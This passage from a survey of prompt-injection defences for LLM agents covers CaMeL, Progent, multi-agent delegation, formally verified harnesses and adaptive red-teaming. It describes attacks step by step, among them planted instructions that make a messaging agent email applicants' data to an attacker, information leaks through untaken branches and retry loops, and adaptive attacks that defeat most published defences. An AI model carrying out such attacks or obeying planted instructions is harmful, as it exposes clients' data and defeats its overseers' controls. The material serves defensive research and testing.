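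In the simplest form of least privilege, the agent chose the tools it would need before reading any untrusted data and lost access to the rest, so an agent asked to summarise mail could not send any. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 7.5%. The defence fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases. And if a user gives one agent several tasks in a row, an attacker could plant an instruction to wait until a later task gives the agent the tool the attack needs.

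CaMeL's designers wrote that their system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, and the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reported that it stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Independent tests confirm the security but not the task performance. Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with five fairly small models on the Slack, travel and banking tasks, against attacks that a language model had improved over six rounds.

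| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The few successful attacks on CaMeL were all in the travel setting, and some may have been wrongly counted as successes. According to Garby and colleagues, in one of the two successful attacks in the CaMeL paper's own tests, the agent had only quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's checker wrongly counted this as obeying the attacker. The attacker in these tests saw only whether each attempt had worked and didn't know which defence was running, so the results don't directly measure how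 well CaMeL resists an attacker who has read the code.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports that none of the full benchmark's 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's code to fit their test and had an interest in their own system doing better, but Ma and colleagues' results were similar.

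### Where the lost tasks go

An ordinary agent looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs to know the output's exact format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add descriptions of these formats to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's designers had done. Most of the remaining failures came from plans that left out a step that only later turned out to be necessary.

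Stronger models write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced agents' task success on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These figures measure only the effect of planning in advance, because the agents ran with no policies on the data passed to tools. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with and without policies, some attacks succeeded without them. Adding policies stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

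Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). It also tracks labels on data, but it calls its planner again at every step with the full history. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted FIDES and CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two versions completed similar numbers of tasks, but the FIDES version processed 29.6 times as much text as an undefended agent, while the CaMeL version processed 1.88 times as much.

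Progent, a lighter system, restricts an agent's tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request and updates the policy as the agent works. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, agents using Progent completed 58% to 79% of tasks, and 0.5% to 7.7% of attacks got through. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, adding Progent cut the completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7% with one model and from 36.7% to 1.7% with another. ROPE, which several of the same researchers designed, requires sensitive values such as a recipient to trace back to the user. It kept most of the utility on AgentDyn and let through less than 3% of attacks, but this result still needs an outside test.

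All of these systems work best when the user says exactly what to do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much of the instruction came from outside text instead of the user. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 43% of cases where the user had specified everything, 64% where the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 88% where the outside text determined what to do. One task of that last type tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the planner wrote a loop that could carry out any tool calls specified in the file, which restored all the power the design had taken from the attacker.

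It is harder to measure what the firm gets for these costs with the newest models, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without any defence. They warn against relying on this, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. This justifies the costs if the assistant handles client files, but perhaps not if it only sorts newsletters.

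### When one agent gives orders to another

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents, with one agent, the orchestrator, giving tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL's controls. The orchestrator directed one agent that could query a database and another that could send email and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same information to an outside email address.

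The database agent returned the records without its planner reading them, and the orchestrator took the same precaution. But it then inserted the summary into the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed the whole sentence to the messaging agent, which treats anything from the orchestrator as the words of a trusted user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted instruction as part of its orders, added a step to the plan, and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

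The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead one agent to pass that data to another as an instruction. The proof assumes only that agents can return a tool's output and use one tool's output in a call to another.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, gives each call between agents two separate channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and the other carries data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't see. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output, and labels travel with the data from one agent to the next.

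They tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the tools, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is small, but all of those attacks used boundary laundering, which an attacker who knew the design would aim for. On AssetOpsBench, the second channel lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

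Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, approach delegation through permissions instead of data. When one prompt gives rise to another, the new prompt gets only the permissions that its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and it inherits everything that any of them forbids. If A stands for what a policy allows and D for what it denies, then

A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

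D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

An intersection can't be larger than any of its parts, so permissions never grow as work passes down the chain. Each prompt also carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its ancestry, so nobody can quietly swap in a parent with a looser policy.

If the original request about the applicants had allowed only Slack messages, this rule would have stopped the stolen email, even with the attacker influencing the messaging agent's planner. It would not have stopped a planted instruction to send the data to the wrong person on Slack. The signature doesn't help there because it identifies which agent wrote a prompt, not whose text influenced it. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their full system detected every attack they tried with no false alarms, but they chose the attacks themselves, and Rajagopalan works for a company that sells the underlying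 platform.

### Checking the action at the last moment

An agent may have good reason to use untrusted text for one part of an action but not for another. For example, a programming agent has to read an error log to learn which file is broken. It can properly take the file's name from the log, but it should not use the log to determine whether a manager has approved the repair. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that makes this distinction just before the harness acts.

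The gate turns the proposed action into a precise description and checks it against three requirements. First, each important field, such as the tool, the recipient or the approval, must come from a source with authority over that field. An untrusted value can fill an important field only if trusted code has checked it and released it for that field alone. Second, someone must have authorised the exact effect of any content that changes how something behaves, such as a program or a database command. Third, the agent must have permission to act at this time and this many times. The gate refuses the action unless it can confirm all three.

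Harcourt's email could then determine which document the mail assistant looks for, but it couldn't mark the document as approved for release or make the assistant send it forty times. CaMeL's labels could support similar rules, but Santos-Grueiro's gate requires the policy to classify every field and rejects any field the policy leaves out.

In a single researcher's preprint, no unauthorised action passed the gate in 400 trials on programming tasks, and the agent completed the task safely in 231 of them (58%). The gate doesn't check whether an authorised action is a good one, so a fully authorised repair can still be wrong.

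### What permissions leave exposed

Someone has to write the policies and keep them current. If the firm's client list admits every address at a free mail provider, the supplier can open an account there. If the list is too short, the harness keeps asking partners to approve ordinary mail, and they stop reading the requests. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both burdens, and Willison says that after two decades in application security he still finds such permission rules hard to get right. An open-source project can ship default policies that many people have reviewed, but those defaults can't include the firm's own clients.

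Some firms may do better with a narrower assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which Willison (2025) discusses, recommends designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. An assistant that can only file invoices and draft replies needs a much shorter policy than one that does whatever a partner asks.

Planted text can also do harm without any forbidden action. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a listing may contain text that makes the quarantined model favour that hotel. The agent follows its plan and stays within its permissions, but the user gets bad advice. In the Harcourt case, the supplier could change a figure in a summary, and the partner might act on it. Willison adds that text on the screen can lead a user to paste private data into a stranger's website, which the assistant isn't allowed to do itself.

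An attacker can also exploit choices already in the plan. If the plan is to send the full contract when the client asks for it and a summary otherwise, a hidden line of text can determine which one the agent sends. The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen, because their plans need branches for whatever may appear on it. Foerster and colleagues got past their own defences with advertising banners that imitated cookie notices.

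These controls also depend on the owner wanting them. A partner in a hurry can give the assistant a token for the whole account, but the firm has good reason to forbid this because the controls protect its clients. Someone who has the weights and wants the same model to write fraudulent invoices has no such reason to keep the controls.

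## What can formal verification prove about an AI system?

CaMeL's labels protect the accounting firm only if the interpreter that enforces them has no holes. Testers can find holes, but they cannot show that none are left. Formal verification sometimes can, by producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. The proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to test.

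### What has to be right for a proof to mean anything

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. For the address check in the firm's mail assistant, it could be:

for every message m and client list L, if the harness sends m, then recipient(m) ∈ L.

A tester would try a few hundred addresses, whereas a proof is derived from the code itself. It might show that only one line sends mail and that the program can't reach this line unless the check has succeeded. People write such proofs in a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, which is built around a small proof checker. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to LCF, an early proof system. Because the checker examines every step, it will reject an invalid proof whether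 a careless mathematician or a language model wrote it.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything. It includes the checker, the specification, and whatever the proof assumes about the compiler and the machine. Specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, a harness that never sends mail meets the specification above, as does one that sends one client's tax return to another client on the list.

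The best-known verified system is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code never do anything that an abstract description of the kernel rules out, so no request from a program can crash the kernel or make it overrun its own memory. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools it needed. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors and showed that the kernel can stop programs from reading each other's data, but not from inferring some of it from timing.

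Publishing a proof suits open design because users can run the checker on their own computers and confirm the result without trusting the people who wrote the proof or reading its 200,000 lines. Unlike many-eyes review, rechecking mostly takes computer time. People still have to read the specification and the list of assumptions, but these are usually much shorter. Attackers will learn from the assumptions to target the hardware instead of the kernel, but the owner can also use them to see what still needs protection.

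### What it means for nothing to leak

The firm would like a proof that no client's secrets reach an outsider. The usual way to make this exact is a property called noninterference. Suppose that someone changes only the secrets and runs the program again. If an outsider can never see any difference, the program has revealed nothing about them. If s and s′ are any two values of the secret data, x is the public input and Out is everything the outsider sees, then

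Out(s, x) = Out(s′, x).

A language model's output is partly random, so a proof that an agent doesn't leak a secret has to compare probability distributions and show that each visible result has the same probability whatever the secret is.

The same definition covers prompt injection if "untrusted" replaces "secret" and "trusted" replaces "public". Changing the text of a stranger's email must then not change anything the program treats as trusted.

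### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL's labels aim at this property, but CaMeL came without a proof, and Garby and colleagues found their two leaks by studying its design. The first is in the branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose that a plan is supposed to keep one client's audit secret from Harcourt, who is on the client list:

```
flag = True
leak = True
if rival.under_audit:
    flag = False
if flag:
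    leak = False
if leak:
    send_email(recipient="Harcourt", body="They are under audit")
```

If the rival is under audit, the program sets `flag` to False, and the interpreter labels `flag` secret because the assignment depended on a secret. The program then skips the line that changes `leak`. The interpreter labels a variable only when it runs an assignment, so `leak` stays public and True, and the program sends the mail. If there is no audit, the program skips the first assignment, sets `leak` to False and sends nothing. Either way, `leak` holds the secret under a public label. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this flaw in 1974, and later designers have repeated it.

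The second leak is outside the interpreter. When an attempt fails, an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels has the planner try again. A plan could be written so that the policy stops it only if a client owes more than £5,000, and whether the attempt fails would then reveal whether the debt is above that amount. Most information-flow systems tolerate one such yes-or-no answer per run, but here each retry can test a different amount, and 14 answers are enough to find a debt below £10,000 to the nearest pound. CaMeL censors the error messages that go back to the planner, which makes the leak harder to exploit but isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

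Both leaks require an unusual plan, and an outsider would struggle to make the planner write one because the planner never reads the mail. They are still flaws, since the labels are partly meant to catch bad plans. A benchmark of planted messages would probably have missed them. Garby and colleagues also noticed that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once a plan inserts it into one of the plan's own strings. Google had published both the design and the code, so outsiders could find these three flaws by reading, but there may be others.

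### LLMbda

To rule out flaws of this kind, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that logicians use to reason about programs. It adds commands to send text to a model, receive its reply, clear the conversation, and fork it, which means working in a temporary copy that is later discarded. CaMeL builds the separation between a planner and a quarantined model into its architecture, whereas an LLMbda program can create it by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, and asking the model to read the untrusted text there.

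Every value carries a label, which is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. Combining two values combines their labels, so a sum of one untrusted number and one secret number has the label {U, S}. The interpreter also labels two less obvious things:

- The current point in the program. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, everything the program computes is secret too.
- The conversation with the model. It takes on the labels of all the text sent so far, and each reply inherits them. If the reply is code, the interpreter runs the code under the same label, so a stranger's words can't become trusted by passing through the model.

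The conversation is the only thing in LLMbda that a program can change in place, so the problem of the untaken branch could reappear there. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program sends the model a message that x is false, then sends a second message to set x to true only if a secret is true, and finally asks for x. If the secret is true, the interpreter stops the program at the second message, because a branch that depends on a secret may not add to a public conversation. The program finishes if the secret is false, so an observer who can see whether it stopped still learns one bit.

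For this reason the theorem that Garby and colleagues prove is slightly weaker than perfect noninterference. Let μ(o) be the probability that the outsider sees result o when one secret is true, and ν(o) the probability when another is. Each may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. Perfect noninterference would require μ = ν. The theorem guarantees instead that a single distribution ω exists with

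μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o) for every result o, and Σω(o) ≤ 1.

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and the outsider learns nothing. Otherwise, the statistical distance between μ and ν, ½Σ|μ(o) − ν(o)|, is at most the average of the two probabilities that a run doesn't finish.

The proof constructs ω using a hypothetical second interpreter that replaces every secret computation with an empty value. This interpreter never reads the secret, so its results can't depend on it. It also produces every public result at least as often as the real interpreter, since skipping a computation can't make a program hang.

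The remaining gap can still leak a secret. Suppose an agent asks the model to toss a coin, hangs if the result matches a secret bit, and otherwise reports the result. It hangs half the time and otherwise reports the opposite of the bit, so anyone who sees a report knows the secret. The theorem allows this, with ω giving each of the two possible reports a probability of one half. The firm should therefore be suspicious of an agent that often fails to finish. It should also not run the agent under a script that restarts it after every failure, because that would recreate CaMeL's retry loop outside the proof.

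### Letting untrusted data through on purpose

Strict labels would make a mail assistant nearly useless. If a partner asks it to pay a bill in an untrusted file, the payment tool will reject the amount and account number because it accepts only trusted values. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` command, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted.

A cautious program endorses only a choice from a short list. For example, a quarantined model might sort an email into one of eight categories, and the program would then endorse the category and use it as the subject of a reply. An attacker who controls the email can affect the subject by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits and can't insert their own text. An account number has no such limit, so a program that endorses one from a file relies on the partner's decision to trust that file.

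Endorsing a value removes the untrusted label U but never the secret label S, so an endorsed password is still secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the confidentiality guarantee holds no matter what a program endorses or what untrusted text an attacker supplies. Endorsing also has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted label, so a stranger can't send code that removes its own label. An earlier careless endorsement could still remove that label, so Garby and colleagues suggest a version of the command that marks endorsed values and prevents anything derived from them from being endorsed again.

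The main benefit for reviewers of an open-source agent is that the exceptions are easy to find. A reviewer can search the program for `endorse` and judge each use, which is much easier than noticing that an interpreter silently treats anything inserted into a string as trusted.

### A verified program that calls an unverified model

A theorem about a language doesn't protect anyone if the software that runs the language has bugs. Garby and colleagues wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean and proved that it behaves as the language's definition requires. As far as they know, it is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about the running program itself.

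The verification does not cover the model. The interpreter reaches the model through a small piece of unverified code that sends a request over the network. The security theorems don't assume that the replies are honest or sensible, so they hold even if the model has a backdoor that no test could find. However, the proof that the interpreter matches the language's definition assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation sent and on chance. If a hosted model carried memories between conversations, a secret could pass from one to another without its label.

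The trusted base also includes the person who writes the tools, who has to label data correctly at its source and put a check in front of every sensitive action. Garby and colleagues note as a limitation that the published version simulates the tools and data inside the LLMbda program, whereas a real mail server would be outside the proof. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so a reader who reruns the checker can confirm that no extra assumption was added. But readers have to request the Lean code, which suits open design less well than a public download would.

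### The banking tests

To see whether such a strict language is usable, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in it, Randori, and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Randori writes a plan and tests it on made-up data until it works, and only then runs it on the real accounts. This lets it correct its mistakes without a retry loop that has access to secrets.

The evaluation paired 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 runs. Randori resisted all but two of the attacks. The evaluation also reran CaMeL with two of the models, but some of its runs under attack didn't complete.

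| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
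| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

CaMeL resisted nearly every attack even with its policies switched off, so the resistance figures provide little evidence about the value of the labels. In about two thirds of the pairs, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never call, so planning before reading the mail is enough to stop it. The difference in completed tasks is more impressive, but part of Randori's advantage comes from looser rules, since it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can bypass them through endorsement. Disabling endorsement reduced the number of tasks Randori completed from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

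In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but the attacker had replaced the file. Randori endorsed the payment details and paid the attacker. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to follow the file, so they could stop this attack only by blocking the task.

### Checking one plan at a time

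LLMbda's guarantee holds for every program written in the language. A verifier can also check each plan just before the agent runs it, so the requirements can vary by job. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) added such a step to CaMeL's public code.

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite map of states, one for each point the program can reach, and notes at each state which tools the plan has called and which arguments are untrusted. A model checker, a program that explores every path through such a map, then tests the plan against rules about time. With AG for "at every point on every path" and AF for "eventually on every path", the firm could require that every client query the assistant opens ends in a reply or goes to a partner:

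AG(open_query ⇒ AF(reply ∨ refer_to_partner)).

CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can't detect that a later step is missing. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns an execution path that breaks it, and the planner uses that path to repair the plan before the agent acts.

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo in this way. The other six depend on facts known only while the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check them. CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for a simulated security team, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test was more a demonstration of CaMeLoT than a fair comparison.

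When a language model derived the rules from the user's request, it picked exactly the right required actions for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. For the other 12, the model checker could give a correct proof about a somewhat wrong requirement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend this kind of proof far beyond an agent's mail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a probability. If A is the system, W the world model and φ the specification, the verifier would have to show something like

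Pr(φ holds | A acts in W) ≥ 1 − ε

for some very small ε.

LLMbda fits this scheme, but its world model is only a few simulated tools and labels for their data, and its specification is one line. Both are much harder to write when the system acts on people and institutions.

Formal verification can't yet certify that an AI system is harmless in general, because a verifier only compares the system with a specification, and nobody can write one for "harm". "This summary doesn't mislead the partner" has no agreed mathematical form, and "this advice doesn't hurt anyone" is even harder to specify. This problem doesn't apply to narrow properties that the firm can define, such as "this mail goes only to a client". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts, placed formal verification of security properties, such as the prevention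 of unauthorised data transfers, ninth on its list of the most important priorities. One author discloses a stake in a company that could profit from this recommendation.

Another objection is that a large model is too complicated to prove anything useful about. Researchers have proved facts about small neural networks, such as that no tiny change to a certain image will alter how the network classifies it. There is no comparable proof that a large language model will refuse every request for malicious software, and it isn't clear how to state one, since the same request can be worded in endless ways. LLMbda avoids this problem by proving a property of the harness that holds whatever the model replies. This works against outside attackers but not against someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the harness.

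### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two papers from 2026 argue that verification has limits that no amount of computing power can overcome. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. Under the desired rulebook, every approval comes with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

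Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and leaks a file if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove a conjecture that mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. More generally, a program can run any computation and leak a file if the computation ends, so that the program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. If a verification system had a certificate for every safe program, we could run the computation and search for a certificate at the same time. Eventually either the computation would end or the search would find a certificate that it never does, which would give us a method for deciding whether any given computation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, so no verification system can certify every safe program.

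Watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation of a rule such as "never leak this file". But Pérez-Acle shows that no procedure can confirm every violation of noninterference, or of a promise that every customer will eventually get an answer. Adding rules doesn't make it possible to approve every acceptable program either, because any sound rulebook of n bits misses some acceptable program only slightly longer than n bits.

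This is compatible with LLMbda's theorem, even though the theorem covers every program in the language. LLMbda's interpreter runs every program and stops any that are about to break the rules, including some that would have done no harm, rather than sorting programs into safe and unsafe ones. The theorem also allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, while under Pérez-Acle's definition, a report that breaks off early for one secret but not for another is a leak.

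A gatekeeper can also refuse whatever it can't certify. Pérez-Acle formalizes this as a checkable list that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Other programs may or may not be on the list. CaMeLoT takes a similar approach. It accepts only plans in a restricted form of Python without open-ended loops, and it assumes that any loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction isn't typical and comes from programs built to cause it. An attacker might build such a program, but a gatekeeper that refuses when in doubt would refuse it.

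The other paper, Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), claims more than it proves. It measures the complexity of an interaction by the length of the shortest program that could print it. Hasan proves that for large enough n, no fixed formal system can prove that a specific interaction both complies with a policy and has a complexity greater than n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the complicated interactions that comply. That doesn't follow, because the complexity is the part that the system can't prove, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed decades ago. The firm's harness can confirm that a message is going to a client without measuring the message's complexity. Hasan's practical suggestion that each action should come with its own proof is sensible even without the theorem.

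### AI systems that write proofs

The older objection to formal verification is that it takes too much labor. seL4 took 20 person-years, and few open-source projects can devote anything close to that. There is now good evidence that language models reduce the labor of finding proofs. Yao gave several models 423 specifications in Lean and had them write the code and a proof that it was correct. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of them when it could search Lean's mathematical library and correct its errors, with at most 50 calls to the model per specification. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so the result doesn't show that a model can write good ones. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests taken from modern code.

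*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a much larger project. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey used consumer AI subscriptions to direct a small group of AI agents that wrote a compiler, a simple operating program and a chip design, with proofs for much of it. He read none of the proofs, because Lean's checker verified them. The five weeks can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years, because the systems are different, Hickey is a specialist who once built a proof assistant, and the account is his own. The proofs cover only part of the chip. In the version he first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 circuits that store a bit came from designs checked in Lean, and the agents had written the rest as ordinary hardware code.

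The specification matters more when proofs are easy to produce, because an agent that can't prove a statement may prove an easier one instead. Hickey forbade his agents to weaken any statement to get a proof through. He also had them restate each specification in simpler terms, with a checked proof that the restatement follows from the original, so that he could read what they had proved. By his account, no false proof got into the record, but the checker and the agents' reviews of each other's work caught about 250 other errors in the two weeks when the agents numbered their catches. These included claims that the measurements didn't fully support.

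## How should a red team test a system whose design is known?

A proof checker can confirm what the harness will do, but nobody can yet prove how a language model will respond when a stranger emails it an instruction to forward the firm's files, so the model has to be tested by attacking it. A red team is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its failures before anyone else does. Its members may be staff, hired experts, members of the public or other AI models.

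In a prompt attack, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and either types a jailbreak or plants an instruction in data that the system will read. Other tests alter the weights to measure how well a model's safeguards survive tampering.

### What the testers may know

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that this measures whether a defence recognises known attacks, not whether it still works after the attacker rewords them. In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the defence works and use the result of each attempt to revise the next.

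Testers who know a system's design can still have different levels of access to the model. Black-box testers can only send the model text and read its output, sometimes with the probability the model gave each word. White-box testers have the weights, so they can also watch the model's internal activity and calculate how a change in the input would affect the output.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a red team must assume that the attacker knows the design, so it must run an adaptive test, with attacks tailored to that design. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) applies the principle to agents by giving the attacker the prompt templates, the tool descriptions and the conventions for calling tools. If the weights are public too, the red team must also run a white-box test, since anyone else can run one. A black-box test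 of a hosted model with private weights matches what an outside attacker can do today, but its results may no longer hold if the weights leak.

Many published defences haven't faced such a test. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that inserts punctuation into a user's prompt to disrupt jailbreaks. They distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows it is there, and one who knows exactly what it inserts and where. They tested the defence on 33 open-weight models against 22 kinds of attack, but they fixed all the attacks in advance, so the results apply only to the unaware attacker. They acknowledge this limit and claim no robustness against someone who knows the rule. But an open-source project that adopted AlcaTRAz would publish the rule with the rest of its code, so it would face attackers who know it.

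### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations released *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

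The attacks came from four families, which all repeat the same loop of proposing some text, scoring the result and using the score to write something better:

- Gradient attacks use the weights to estimate which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
- Search attacks have a language model produce variations on the best attempts so far.
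- Human attackers rely on their own ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt marks untrusted text, repeats the user's request or tells the model to refuse harm | Over 95% against two defences, up to 98% against a third |
| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% against three defences |
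| Filtering | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | Over 90% against three defences, 71% against a fourth |
| Secret knowledge | The system runs a hidden check that attackers supposedly don't know about | 95% against one defence; the other failed in every case |

The gap between static and adaptive tests is clearest for two of the prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special symbols, so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the user's request didn't help against attacks written to look like part of the task.

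On a subset of the scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, but the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These percentages don't show how hard the defences are to break, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and asked only whether each defence would fail. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the figures shouldn't be used to rank them. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

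Tests of MELON, one of the secret-knowledge defences, provide a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden, harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call as caused by planted text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Hiding the design would therefore have raised the share of attacks stopped from 5% to 24%, which is a real gain but not enough to make MELON safe to rely on.

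### What has held up since

All 12 defences depend on a model to resist or recognise the attack. Permission systems such as CaMeL and Progent use ordinary code to decide what an agent may do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that these systems had mostly faced only static tests. They attacked Progent at its weakest point, the language model that updates its policy, with planted text that presented the malicious action as routine and already approved. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while their adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

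That result is encouraging but small, and it comes from a company that sells agent security tools. The researchers tried a single hand-written template on a weak open-weight model, and they suspect that the template's milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Ma and colleagues' attacker, which rarely got past CaMeL, wasn't told which defence it was facing. So neither test combined full knowledge of the design with a serious effort to optimise the attack.

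In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from another model under nine defence configurations, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

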